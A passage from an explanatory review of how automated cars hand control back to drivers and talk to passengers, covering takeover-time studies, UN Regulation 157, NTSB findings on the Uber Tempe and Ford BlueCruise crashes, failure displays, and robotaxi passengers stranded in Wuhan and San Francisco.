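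The choice of distribution matters most in the tail. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a share of 10% above five seconds, nearly the same as the lognormal, but only about 0.15% above seven, roughly a seventh of the lognormal estimate. We can't tell from Körber and colleagues' experiment which distribution is right, because its time budget was seven seconds. Estimating how often the slowest drivers would run out of time would require a much larger experiment with a longer budget.

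Drivers also need time to act after the first input. Liang and colleagues cite a study that compared margins of three, four, five and six seconds between the driver's response and the limit. Four seconds was the shortest margin that kept collisions within the rate the researchers had set. If Körber and colleagues' drivers needed the same margin, a seven-second budget would be enough only for those who responded within three seconds. On the lognormal assumption, 63% would take longer. The two experiments involved different situations, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests a budget can be twice the average takeover time and still give most drivers too little time.

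The published averages also exclude some of the worst failures. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers left out of the mean any case in which the driver did not react at all. These cases matter most for the frequency claim, and a mean response time cannot show how common they are. Zhang and colleagues accept that their analysis cannot support conclusions about crash risk or general rules on how much time is safe.

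### How much time to allow

Researchers have most often tested giving distracted drivers seven seconds to take over. The times they recommend range from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because they judge success differently. One team recommended ten seconds as a compromise between safety and efficiency, while another reported that older drivers felt better with 45 seconds than with 15. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found seven seconds suitable at speeds between 100 and 130 km/h but too long at 80 km/h.

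Liang and colleagues propose that the quality of the outcome follows an inverted U as the time budget grows. When the budget is shorter than the driver's takeover time, the result is poor and may be a collision. Results improve with a longer budget because the driver has time to look around and choose a manoeuvre. Beyond some point, extra time no longer improves safety, and the overall outcome slowly declines because the takeover becomes inefficient and the driver may dismiss the request as a false alarm.

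The rising side of the curve has good experimental support, but the falling side is a hypothesis. Liang and colleagues based the curve on their reading of the literature, did not fit it to data, and call for simulator experiments to test it. The decline also depends on their choice of outcome, which combines safety with comfort and efficiency. They expect safety alone to stay high as the time budget grows. A designer who cares mainly about crashes would therefore have little reason to shorten a long budget, unless drivers start to ignore early requests. Forster and colleagues saw no sign of that with a 20-second budget. Most of their drivers acted in the first 10 seconds, although each made only two takeovers, too few to become complacent.

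Since no single budget suits everyone, Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should set one for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The prediction would use traffic conditions, sensors in the wheel and pedals, and cameras that show where the driver is looking. A driver holding a tablet in heavy traffic would get an earlier request than one watching an empty road. The buffer allows for errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to carry out the manoeuvre.

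From ten earlier studies, Liang and colleagues calculate an average buffer of 6.00 seconds and an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, and infer that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. That inference is shaky because in eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested, and two of those eight had tested only one. The buffer therefore partly reflects which budgets researchers chose to test, as well as what drivers needed. The average buffer also depends heavily on one study that recommended 15 seconds, and falls to about 5.3 seconds without it.

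Predicting how long a slow driver might take would be safer than predicting the average. Assuming response times are lognormally distributed, 95% of the younger drivers in Körber and colleagues' study would respond within 5.7 seconds in heavy traffic. Adding the four-second margin gives a time budget of 9.7 seconds, well above the usual seven.

An adaptive budget has a more basic limit in emergencies, because a car cannot request a takeover before it detects the problem. If its sensors pick up an obstacle 200 metres ahead at 120 km/h, the driver has six seconds, even if the software predicts that the driver needs ten. The car can gain some time by slowing down. At a steady 80 km/h, the same 200 metres would take nine seconds, but the car would gain less than the full three seconds because it would cover part of the distance while braking. Adaptive budgets would probably help most with events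 known in advance, such as a motorway exit or roadworks on the map.

### What the request should contain

A visual signal alone is a poor choice for a takeover request, because a driver who is reading may not see it. Liang and colleagues reproduce results from Yoon and colleagues (2019), who tested visual, sound and vibration signals in every combination. Among drivers talking on the phone, mean takeover time was 2.56 seconds with a visual signal, 2.49 with vibration and 2.32 with sound. Drivers responded faster to every pair of signals, with means of 2.11 to 2.18 seconds, but using all three brought no further gain, with a mean of 2.22 seconds. These differences are small compared with the variation between drivers, as the standard deviations were around one second.

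Some drivers cannot hear a takeover request that relies on sound. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) tested silent requests. The 40 participants drove in a simulator at about 97 km/h until roadworks blocked the lane. Half wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise. Drivers responded in 2.13 seconds when the request combined a visual signal with seat vibrations, compared with 2.50 seconds for the visual signal alone and 2.55 seconds for vibration alone.

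The drivers with muffled hearing did not perform significantly differently from the others, but the comparison was too small to rule out a modest difference. Nobody in the experiment reported hearing loss, and people who have been deaf for years may scan the road more than someone who has just put in earplugs. All the participants were also 44 or younger, whereas hearing loss is most common in old age. Still, the experiment suggests that a car can alert drivers without sound if it uses two other channels.

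Chu and colleagues also varied the information in the request. The plain version was a red circle or a simple vibration. The instruction version showed an arrow towards the safer lane, and the traffic version showed a car approaching from behind on the left or right. Vibrations conveyed the same information by moving across or along the seat.

Drivers first moved the wheel or brake after 1.45 seconds with the plain alert, 1.58 with the traffic message and 1.61 with the instruction. Interpreting the message added about 0.15 seconds, or four metres of travel. But when the request used both sight and touch, drivers drove more smoothly afterwards with the traffic message. Peak acceleration, which is higher when a driver brakes or swerves abruptly, averaged 7.60 m/s² with the traffic message and 9.08 with the plain alert. Responding four metres later seems acceptable for a gentler manoeuvre unless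 the obstacle is very close.

When drivers received the instruction through vibration alone, takeover time rose to 2.94 seconds, the longest in the experiment, probably because they had to translate an unfamiliar pattern into a direction. A car should not rely on vibration patterns that its owner may feel only a few times a year.

Speech is easier to understand than a vibration pattern but takes longer to deliver. Forster and colleagues compared a warning tone with the same tone followed by a recorded voice that said, in German, "Unclear lane ahead, please take over soon." Drivers had 20 seconds to respond. The table gives the average time drivers took to reach each step.

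| Step | Tone only | Tone and speech |
|---|---|---|
| First look at the road | 1.29 s | 1.42 s |
| Hand on the wheel | 7.84 s | 5.66 s |
| Magazine down, both hands free | 9.12 s | 6.13 s |
| Automation switched off | 9.86 s | 8.26 s |

Speech significantly affected only the two middle steps. The tone was enough to make people look up, and the words seem to have helped them decide to stop reading. Sixteen of the 17 people preferred the version with speech, while the other person thought the speech might become annoying.

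The result depended on the order of the drives. Drivers who heard the tone first did markedly better with speech in the second drive, but those who heard speech first did about equally well in both. If practice and speech helped by similar amounts, that would explain the pattern, because the first group had both advantages in the second drive, while the second group's practice made up for the loss of speech. With so few drivers and only two takeovers each, the experiment can't reliably separate the two effects.

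The sentence also lasted 3.5 seconds. That is harmless when the driver has 20 seconds to respond, but it would use up most of the time if the driver had only five. A shorter phrase, such as "lane closed, take over", might keep some of the benefit.

A car can avoid this conflict by telling the driver about the traffic before it requests a takeover. Mahajan and colleagues tried this with 24 people, who each made two simulated drives with about 25 minutes of automation. In one drive, a voice assistant started a conversation at least every three minutes. It mentioned speed limits, a pedestrian crossing ahead and the distance to the car in front, but also offered to play music. It started no new conversation in the last minute before the takeover request.

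Mahajan and colleagues estimated that drivers got their hands, feet and eyes ready 39% faster after the drive with the assistant. The drivers also looked more often at the road ahead, at objects beside it and at the traffic light they were approaching. Six drivers nodded off at some point without the assistant and were startled by the request, but none did with it.

The experiment does not show that information about traffic kept people awake, because there was no comparison with an assistant that talked only about music or the news. Any conversation might have had the same effect. The researchers measured physical readiness, which a driver can have without understanding, as Forster and colleagues' driver showed. Keeping the driver awake is still valuable, because a driver who sleeps through the request cannot respond to it, however it is worded.

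Across these experiments, extra information helped when the driver had time to use it. A car that has only a few seconds should send a plain alert through at least two senses, and add a familiar picture of the danger if it can. With 20 seconds, it can explain in words.

### What the UN rules require

Carmakers have put few Level 3 systems on the market. In 2021, Honda began leasing 100 Legend saloons with a Level 3 system in Japan. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in 2022, and BMW followed with Personal Pilot L3 in 2024. Both German systems were designed for motorways and at first worked only up to 60 km/h, so in practice drivers could use them only in traffic jams. Carmakers add and withdraw such options by country and model year, so a system that has been launched may no longer be available to order.

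UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, sets the conditions for approving cars of this kind in Europe, Japan and other places that apply it. Its term for a takeover request is "transition demand". A 2022 amendment raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes.

Under the rules adopted in 2020, the timing of the takeover request depends on its cause. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the request early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. It must make the warning more insistent within four seconds and keep driving in the meantime.

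If the driver still does not respond, the car begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins this manoeuvre, unless the automation or the vehicle has a severe fault. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without relying on the driver.

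Experiments that gave drivers five or seven seconds allowed less time than the ten the regulation normally requires, so their results apply mostly to severe faults and to countries with looser rules. Ten seconds is close to the 9.7 calculated from Körber and colleagues' data with a four-second margin. It is still too short for some drivers who take over at their own pace, and far shorter than the 35 to 40 seconds that drivers' steering took to recover in Merat and colleagues' experiment. The automatic stop protects drivers who do not respond, but not those who take over promptly and then drive badly.

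The regulation also requires the car to confirm that the driver is attentive before it releases control to a driver who takes hold of the wheel during a takeover request. The car can do this, for example, by checking that the driver's eyes are on the road or the mirrors. Drivers can still override the system by steering or braking firmly enough. A driver who looks straight ahead without realising that the lane is closed would pass the gaze check.

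Before any takeover request, the car has to monitor whether the driver is available, so a sleeping driver should trigger a warning before road conditions require a takeover. The car must find at least two signs of availability within the previous 30 seconds, such as blinking or a deliberate movement of the head or body. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds without a reaction it issues a takeover request.

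All these safeguards depend on the car recognising that it needs help, and some failures produce no request at all.

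## Failures that the vehicle does not announce

Engineers call a failure silent when the automation does not detect it or does not announce it. The best-documented case happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces what the software did from moment to moment.

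The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own experimental automation. It drove itself along mapped routes while one employee, the operator, sat behind the wheel. Like a Level 2 driver, she had to watch the road constantly.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected the woman, about 350 feet ahead. The times of the operator's glances come from video and are approximate.

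| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes the label to "other" and predicts no movement | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Changes the label to vehicle, still with no movement | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that the "vehicle" will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
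| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the label to bicycle and predicts no movement | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Changes the label to "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes the label to bicycle, fully in the car's path; can no longer steer around it; holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
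| 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The changing labels mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. Each time the label changed, the software discarded those positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects and did not recognize that she was crossing. Uber also had not designed the software to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although it trained its operators to watch for them.

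Uber added the one-second delay deliberately, and told the NTSB it feared that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. It limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and treated any situation that needed harder or more abrupt braking as an emergency. In an emergency, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it sounded no alert when the second began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently.

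By a rough calculation, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Police found in tests that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so without the delay the car might still have hit the woman, but much more slowly.

### The message that never came

Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software did not detect that its predictions were wrong, so it gave no warning. For the next second, it registered an emergency but, by design, did not announce it.

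The repeated relabelling was good evidence that the software had no stable interpretation of something ahead, yet the operator received no indication of this. A dashboard tablet showed the route and the car's progress and let her record unusual events, but Uber had not designed it to show when the software was uncertain about an object. The car did warn of failures it could detect. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert sounded because the automation was about to disengage, and the operator took control three seconds later.

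Sounding the final alert a second earlier, 1.2 seconds before impact, would probably have gained the operator only a fraction of a second, because she looked up about a second before impact, before any alert sounded. A useful warning had to come sooner. The Volvo's factory system might have given one, but Uber's automation disabled it because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands.

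Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with the factory system switched on. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. Even if the driver did nothing, the car missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety centre, the standard car also either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

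The automatic braking mattered more than the warning. To stop in time, a driver would have had to brake fully within about 1.4 seconds of the warning, but urgent takeovers in simulators average 2.25 seconds.

### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including for 26.5 seconds straight on the same road on the previous lap.

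An attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash. The NTSB estimates that such a driver had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking. That estimate seems about a second too low, because it allows 2.1 seconds for the car to stop, as if the car kept its full speed while braking. A braking car covers only about half as much ground in that time.

The operator could have seen the woman without a message from the car, so the missing information was not the whole cause. It mattered because Uber relied on a person to catch the software's errors, and people are poor at watching for rare failures. Research in aviation and industry shows that people supervising automation become worse at noticing its failures as it becomes more reliable. The operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. We can't know what she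 expected that night, but NTSB describes her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency.

Uber had weakened the human safeguard as well. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew from two people to one, partly to run more cars. A camera filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment, oversight and measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly affected by drugs.

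After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, kept the Volvo system switched on and put a second person back in the car. It also installed cameras that alerted the operator if they looked away for several seconds. In Uber's simulation, the revised software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is weak evidence that the software would handle other hazards, because the engineers already knew which one it had to handle.

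### Ford's BlueCruise and stopped cars

The Tempe car was experimental, but a similar gap exists in cars that people can buy. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways as long as they keep watching the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two night-time crashes in early 2024 in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph. One person died in San Antonio, Texas, and two in Philadelphia. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered away.

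Above 65 mph, the cruise control in Ford's BlueCruise does not slow for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford designed it this way because the sensors may mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. Drivers can still use hands-free driving up to 80 mph. The dashboard icons show whether they must hold the wheel, but the owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit. A driver who has seen the car slow smoothly for stopped traffic at 50 mph could reasonably expect the same at 70.

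The Mach-E also has separate emergency braking, which can respond to stationary vehicles at higher speeds. It needs high confidence from the radar and camera together, which Ford told NTSB it would not expect at motorway speed in the dark.

In the San Antonio crash, the car alerted the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact to look at the road. Neither alert warned him about the stopped Honda ahead. In the last five seconds he kept looking at the central screen, probably for directions to a charging station, and glanced at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total. Ford's monitoring system alerts a driver who looks away for five continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road resets the timer. The software therefore rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, until the crash.

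Information failed to pass in either direction. The driver had no sign that the car would not brake, and the car's reading of the driver was wrong. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably using a phone, and Ford's camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

Other causes were at least as important in Philadelphia. The driver was impaired by alcohol, cannabis may have made the impairment worse, and the car was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. In San Antonio, the driver of the stationary Honda had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for impairment, which may be why he had stopped in the middle lane. In both cases a driver just ahead of the Ford avoided the stationary cars, although the one in Philadelphia lost control after swerving. Drivers who were watching the road could therefore see the hazards,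 but they had little time to react.

NTSB made six new recommendations. It asked the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to require:

- driver monitoring that limits disengagement and misuse
- recording of the automation's status and alerts
- automatic notice to the manufacturer after a serious crash.

It asked Ford to count repeated short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, keep emergency braking switched on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and curb excessive speed. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that address the known limits of such systems. None of the six recommendations specifically calls for a display that shows drivers when the car has stopped responding to stationary vehicles, although the guidelines could include one.

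Nobody knows how often such failures occur. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that Ford's customers had driven a billion hands-free miles by autumn 2026. The count of crashes over that distance is unreliable. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Near misses that a driver corrected are even less likely to be recorded.

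Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the regulator is examining comma.ai's driver-assistance software after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11. An open investigation does not establish that the software failed.

Carmakers sometimes withhold information the public needs to identify these failures. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two cases in which a Tesla was stationary in a live traffic lane with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars were stationary from its reports, so outsiders can't tell whether the cars gave any warning.

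A crash with automation engaged is not always a silent failure. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Texas case in which a Tesla drove into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Investigators found the driver had overridden the automation by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

### Showing what the car detects and what it plans

Software cannot warn the driver of an error it has not detected, but it might show enough of its working for the driver to notice the error. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 drivers aged 23 to 42 in a moving simulator in Guangzhou, China. All of them had used driver-assistance systems or said they were familiar with them.

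Each driver met six silent failures on a city route. In three the hazard was in plain view, such as roadworks, and in three something hid it at first, such as a parked car with a pedestrian behind it. Half the drivers drove by day and half by night. Each had one of four displays, projected over the view of the road:

- No added information.
- Perception: coloured boxes and labels around the objects that the software had detected.
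- Intention: a green line showing the planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for stopping.
- Perception and intention together.

When the automation failed, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran through the hazard, or both. No alarm sounded. Drivers had about ten seconds between the first visible clue and the collision.

The published table gives outcomes for 218 of the 288 failures, and drivers took over in time in 186 of them. The type of display did not significantly affect their success in statistical terms (*p* = 0.2). Light and visibility mattered much more. Drivers took over 0.59 seconds later at night than by day, and 1.06 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view. These differences are large given that the average takeover came only 1.1 seconds before the collision.

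The displays did affect what drivers reported afterwards. Drivers with the perception display rated their situation awareness higher than drivers with no display or with both kinds of information. The intention display raised trust, with or without the perception display. But trust is useful only as far as it matches what the system can do, and these drivers came to trust automation more while it was failing every few minutes.

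Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising awareness, which predicted success. They used path analysis, which divides an effect into a part that runs through awareness and a remainder. The part through awareness was positive for all three displays, at 0.43 for perception, 0.33 for intention and 0.21 for the two combined. But for the intention display the remainder was −0.34, which almost exactly cancels the positive part. The remainder was too uncertain to show that the display did harm, but there is also no evidence in these figures that showing the planned path alone helped drivers catch errors.

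Another weakness of the indirect effect is that drivers rated their awareness after each event, and someone who has just avoided a crash may well report having been more aware. The paper is also inconsistent about night driving. Its tables show lower awareness at night, but its discussion reports the opposite.

The displays may still be useful, because with only 12 drivers per display, the experiment had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Perception displays look the more promising of the two, and adding the planned path brought no measurable benefit. A larger study might settle both points.

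A harder problem is that the participants expected failures. They practised one silent failure beforehand and then met another about every five minutes. The operator in Tempe had no such reason to stay alert, and a display on the windscreen would not have helped her while she was looking at her phone.

### Early warnings and false alarms

Wang and colleagues left confidence scores off their displays to avoid overloading drivers, so they did not test whether showing uncertainty helps. A continuous uncertainty display might turn an object's box amber whenever the software keeps changing the object's label. In Tempe, the amber box could have appeared about five seconds before impact, well before the software registered an emergency.

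An automated vehicle's software is often uncertain about harmless things, such as a shadow or a plastic bag. Suppose a fleet's software is uncertain about a million objects, 10 of which are hazards it is about to mishandle. As a car gets closer to an object, its sensors collect more data and the software can rule out more of the harmless ones.

| Time of warning (illustrative) | Real hazards flagged, out of 10 | False warnings | Share of warnings that are genuine |
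|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds before impact | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 2.5 seconds before impact | 9 | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 1 second before impact | 9 | 10 | About 1 in 2 |

The earliest warning is wrong about 1% of the harmless objects, so a driver who passes 100 doubtful but harmless objects an hour would get a false warning every hour and a genuine one about every 1,100 hours. Most people would stop paying attention long before the first genuine warning. They would probably believe the latest warning, but few could act in the one second it leaves them.

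Uber and Ford both dealt with false alarms by limiting the automation's response and relying on the driver to compensate. Their concern about false alarms was reasonable. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay by a former NHTSA adviser, notes that by May 2022 the regulator had received 758 complaints of Teslas braking for no apparent reason. Uber and Ford's mistake was not telling the driver about the limits, which left the driver with no reason to watch more closely.

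One compromise is to match the signal to the degree of danger. A faint change in colour barely disturbs an attentive driver, even if it is usually a false alarm, and the car can save sounds for likely collisions. But a faint signal reaches only people who are already looking at the road. To reach drivers who aren't, the car has to monitor their eyes reliably and sound an alert when they look away for too long, whether or not there is a hazard. This alert can sound even when the software has not detected its own mistake.

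The car can also slow down when its software is uncertain what an object is. If Uber's software had braked gently, at 2 m/s², when the label began switching back and forth 3.8 seconds before impact, then by a rough calculation the car would have reached the woman's path almost a second later, at about 24 mph instead of 39, and she might have walked clear of it. Slowing for every uncertain object would annoy drivers and could cause rear-end collisions, so this works best where the software is seldom uncertain or the car is already travelling slowly.

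Lower speeds ease the dilemma because the car has more time to identify an object before it must act. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing its one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. Ford's cruise control can respond to stationary vehicles when the car is traveling below 65 mph. The NTSB wants guidelines that include top speeds for automation based on what each system can do. A carmaker whose sensors can't reliably tell a stopped car from a bridge at 70 mph would then have to limit hands-free driving to a speed at which they can.

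## What passengers need to hear when a driverless car fails

Passengers in a driverless car cannot take over as a driver could, so a message about a failure should instead help them decide whether to stay in the car, get out or call for help. It should also keep them from trusting the car too much or too little. Loughborough University's *Expert Comment* describes an emergency in a driverless taxi as a chain of decisions, in which passengers recognise danger, assess the risk, communicate with the system and recover afterwards. A chime or a line of text on a screen mainly helps passengers recognise danger.

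### Stranded in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Police blamed a system malfunction. Some of the taxis stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road while traffic passed on both sides, according to Courthouse News' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*. Police reported no injuries, but Wang Zhen's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

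Other passengers' accounts appeared in Insurance Journal (2026), City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan*, Information Age's *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* and Wired's *Robotaxi Outage in China Leaves Passengers Stranded on Highways*.

| Passenger | Who the passenger reached | How it ended | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luka, on an expressway | Customer service, after more than a dozen calls over 30 minutes; an agent asked him to stay in the car | After an hour in the car he called the police, who found someone to drive it to a safe place; he was stuck for nearly two hours | Insurance Journal |
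| Zhou, on an elevated road | Customer service, after "a long time"; an agent promised a specialist | Nobody came in an hour and a half; passing traffic police rescued her | City News Service |
| Rider whose car stopped after a corner | The screen promised staff in five minutes; when nobody came, the rider pressed the SOS button and heard that staff were on their way | The rider opened the door and left | Courthouse News |
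| Rider on an overpass | Customer service, after repeated calls from 9 pm; each agent said a specialist was coming | The order was cancelled after 10.30 pm, with the rider still on the overpass | Information Age |
| Rider who posted a video of the SOS button | Nobody; the phone line did not connect and the button showed as unavailable | She forced the door open and got out once traffic behind had stopped | Wired |

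Reaching someone did little to help the riders in these five accounts. Three of the four who got through were told that help was coming, and none of those three reported that it came. The accounts can't show how often calls for help failed that night, because people with the worst waits are the most likely to describe them in public.

Promising staff in five minutes may have been worse than giving no estimate, because a passenger who believes help is minutes away has a good reason to sit still and not call the police. Yet the police ended the wait for both Luka and Zhou. It would have been more useful to admit that nobody knew when staff would arrive, and to tell passengers in a live traffic lane to call the police at once.

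Passengers also lacked clear advice about the doors. Zhou's car had warned her not to open them. A traffic officer later said that the doors could be opened but that some passengers hesitated because of the traffic, according to GDN Online. Passengers need to know whether the doors will open and whether getting out is safer than staying inside. It may be safer to stay inside on a ring road but to get out if the cabin is filling with smoke.

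These cases don't fit the repair claim well, because the passengers soon realised that the exchange had failed, and several had an hour or more to fix it. The weak point was the company's support, as it was for the San Francisco dispatcher on hold. Luka got help only when he called the police instead.

### When a person does answer

In November 2026, a Waymo passenger in San Francisco, Stefano Scalia, found a loaded pistol in the car. He pressed the support button and reached an agent. KQED's *Waymo Says It's Reviewing Customer Service After Passenger Finds Loaded Gun* recounts what he posted online. The first agent told him that Waymo did not allow weapons, which implied that the gun was his. He pleaded to speak to someone more senior, and that person said they would tell police that he was "in a Waymo in north beach with a gun". Scalia got out and called 911 himself to explain that he was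 unarmed.

Waymo says instead that a specialist assured Scalia he was innocent and told police that he had found the gun and was waiting outside, unarmed. Both accounts could be accurate if the specialist took over after the exchanges that alarmed Scalia. The sentence he remembers was literally true but dangerous, because police who heard it might have expected an armed man. A read-back would have exposed the problem before anyone called the police.

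Sometimes the danger is over before a person can help. ABC7 Los Angeles' *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026) reports that in May 2026, a Waymo car carrying Elliot Slade and his fiancée drove through the cones of a motorway construction zone and sped up. A highway patrol car followed, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo". Slade said they feared for their lives. Moneywise reports that the episode lasted about 20 seconds and that Waymo's representative came on the line only after the car had stopped in a residential street. Nobody could reliably join a call, understand the situation and give useful advice in 20 seconds, so any message to the couple in that time would have had to come from the car.

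### What passengers want from the car

Cherin Lim's doctoral dissertation at the University of Washington, *Human-AI Interaction in Vehicles During Safety-critical Events* (2026), is the most sustained attempt to work out what a car should say at such moments. Only its abstract is public. The abstract makes the direction of the findings clear but gives no sample sizes or effect sizes for any of the six studies, so the strength of the findings is unknown.

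Lim first interviewed owners of partly automated cars about the information and controls they would expect during a failure. These owners are used to being able to take over, so they may not want the same things as someone in the back seat of a taxi. Surveys of people who ride in driverless shuttle buses are more relevant. In *Expectations of Emergency Communication Systems in Autonomous Bus Shuttles*, respondents preferred a voice call to the control centre for a fire or a medical emergency, but an SOS button for a robbery, because pressing it does not draw attention. *Safety and security perception in shared autonomous shuttles*, which combined a survey of 66 people with a field study of 12, found that passengers favoured brief messages that used both sound and images, including in emergencies.

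During a robbery, the car may not detect that anything is wrong. Gazetteer SF's *Viral incident shows passenger stuck in Waymo* describes a Waymo car waiting at a traffic light while a man tried the door handle and then pulled out a knife. The software may have registered only an ordinary red light. The rider had to report the emergency, and an assistant that replied loudly could have made it worse.

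In Lim's second study, people in a driving simulator experienced failures and received one fixed message in response. She concluded that neither a fault-free drive nor a fixed message was enough to restore trust to an appropriate level, and that the car should start a conversation. The second conclusion goes further than the result, because the study did not test whether a conversation would do more.

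In *Designing Human-AI Interaction in Vehicles during Safety-Critical Events*, a summary of her early work for a talk, Lim also stressed that the driving experience itself plays a significant part in repairing trust, beyond any explanation the system gives. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) supports this. The study varied how risky participants believed automated vehicles to be and whether the simulated car made errors. These beliefs affected trust initially, but after the drive only the car's performance had a significant direct effect. Better-worded messages are unlikely to make up for a car that keeps driving badly, and they should not.

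That experiment also complicates Lim's third study, a survey on how different failures affect trust and perceived risk. She compared security failures with mechanical ones, and errors of perception with errors of planning, and recommended that cars adapt their response to the risk of the failure and to each person's appetite for risk. *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, a simulation study, supports adapting to the risk of the failure, since active attacks made passengers feel less safe than passive ones did. The case for adapting to each person's appetite for risk is weaker, because people who answer a survey have only their beliefs to go on, and in the 2025 experiment such beliefs mattered little once people had watched the car drive. The drives were short, though, which the researchers suggest may have favoured immediate impressions.

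In her fourth study, Lim analysed passengers' social media posts about their rides and found that they needed the car to act more like a human driver in unsafe situations, above all by speaking to them. Interviews and posts are good at revealing needs that designers overlooked, but passengers seldom post about rides where they didn't mind the car's silence. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) also found that users noticed the absence of human social norms, and that their views on safety were polarised. Some passengers may want a reassuring voice, while others may find one alarming.

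Lim then built a proof-of-concept model that monitors what passengers say and adapts its replies to their emotional state. She also ran a co-design study to turn the findings into guidelines. Her sixth study tested the resulting design in a simulator.

### Why more trust is not always better

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. UC San Diego's *Designing Smart and Autonomous Vehicles* describes how people leave a good system unused when they trust it too little, and rely on it where they should not when they trust it too much. A passenger with too little trust might climb out into traffic when the car has stopped for a harmless reason, while one with too much might sit calmly in a car that is about to enter a construction zone.

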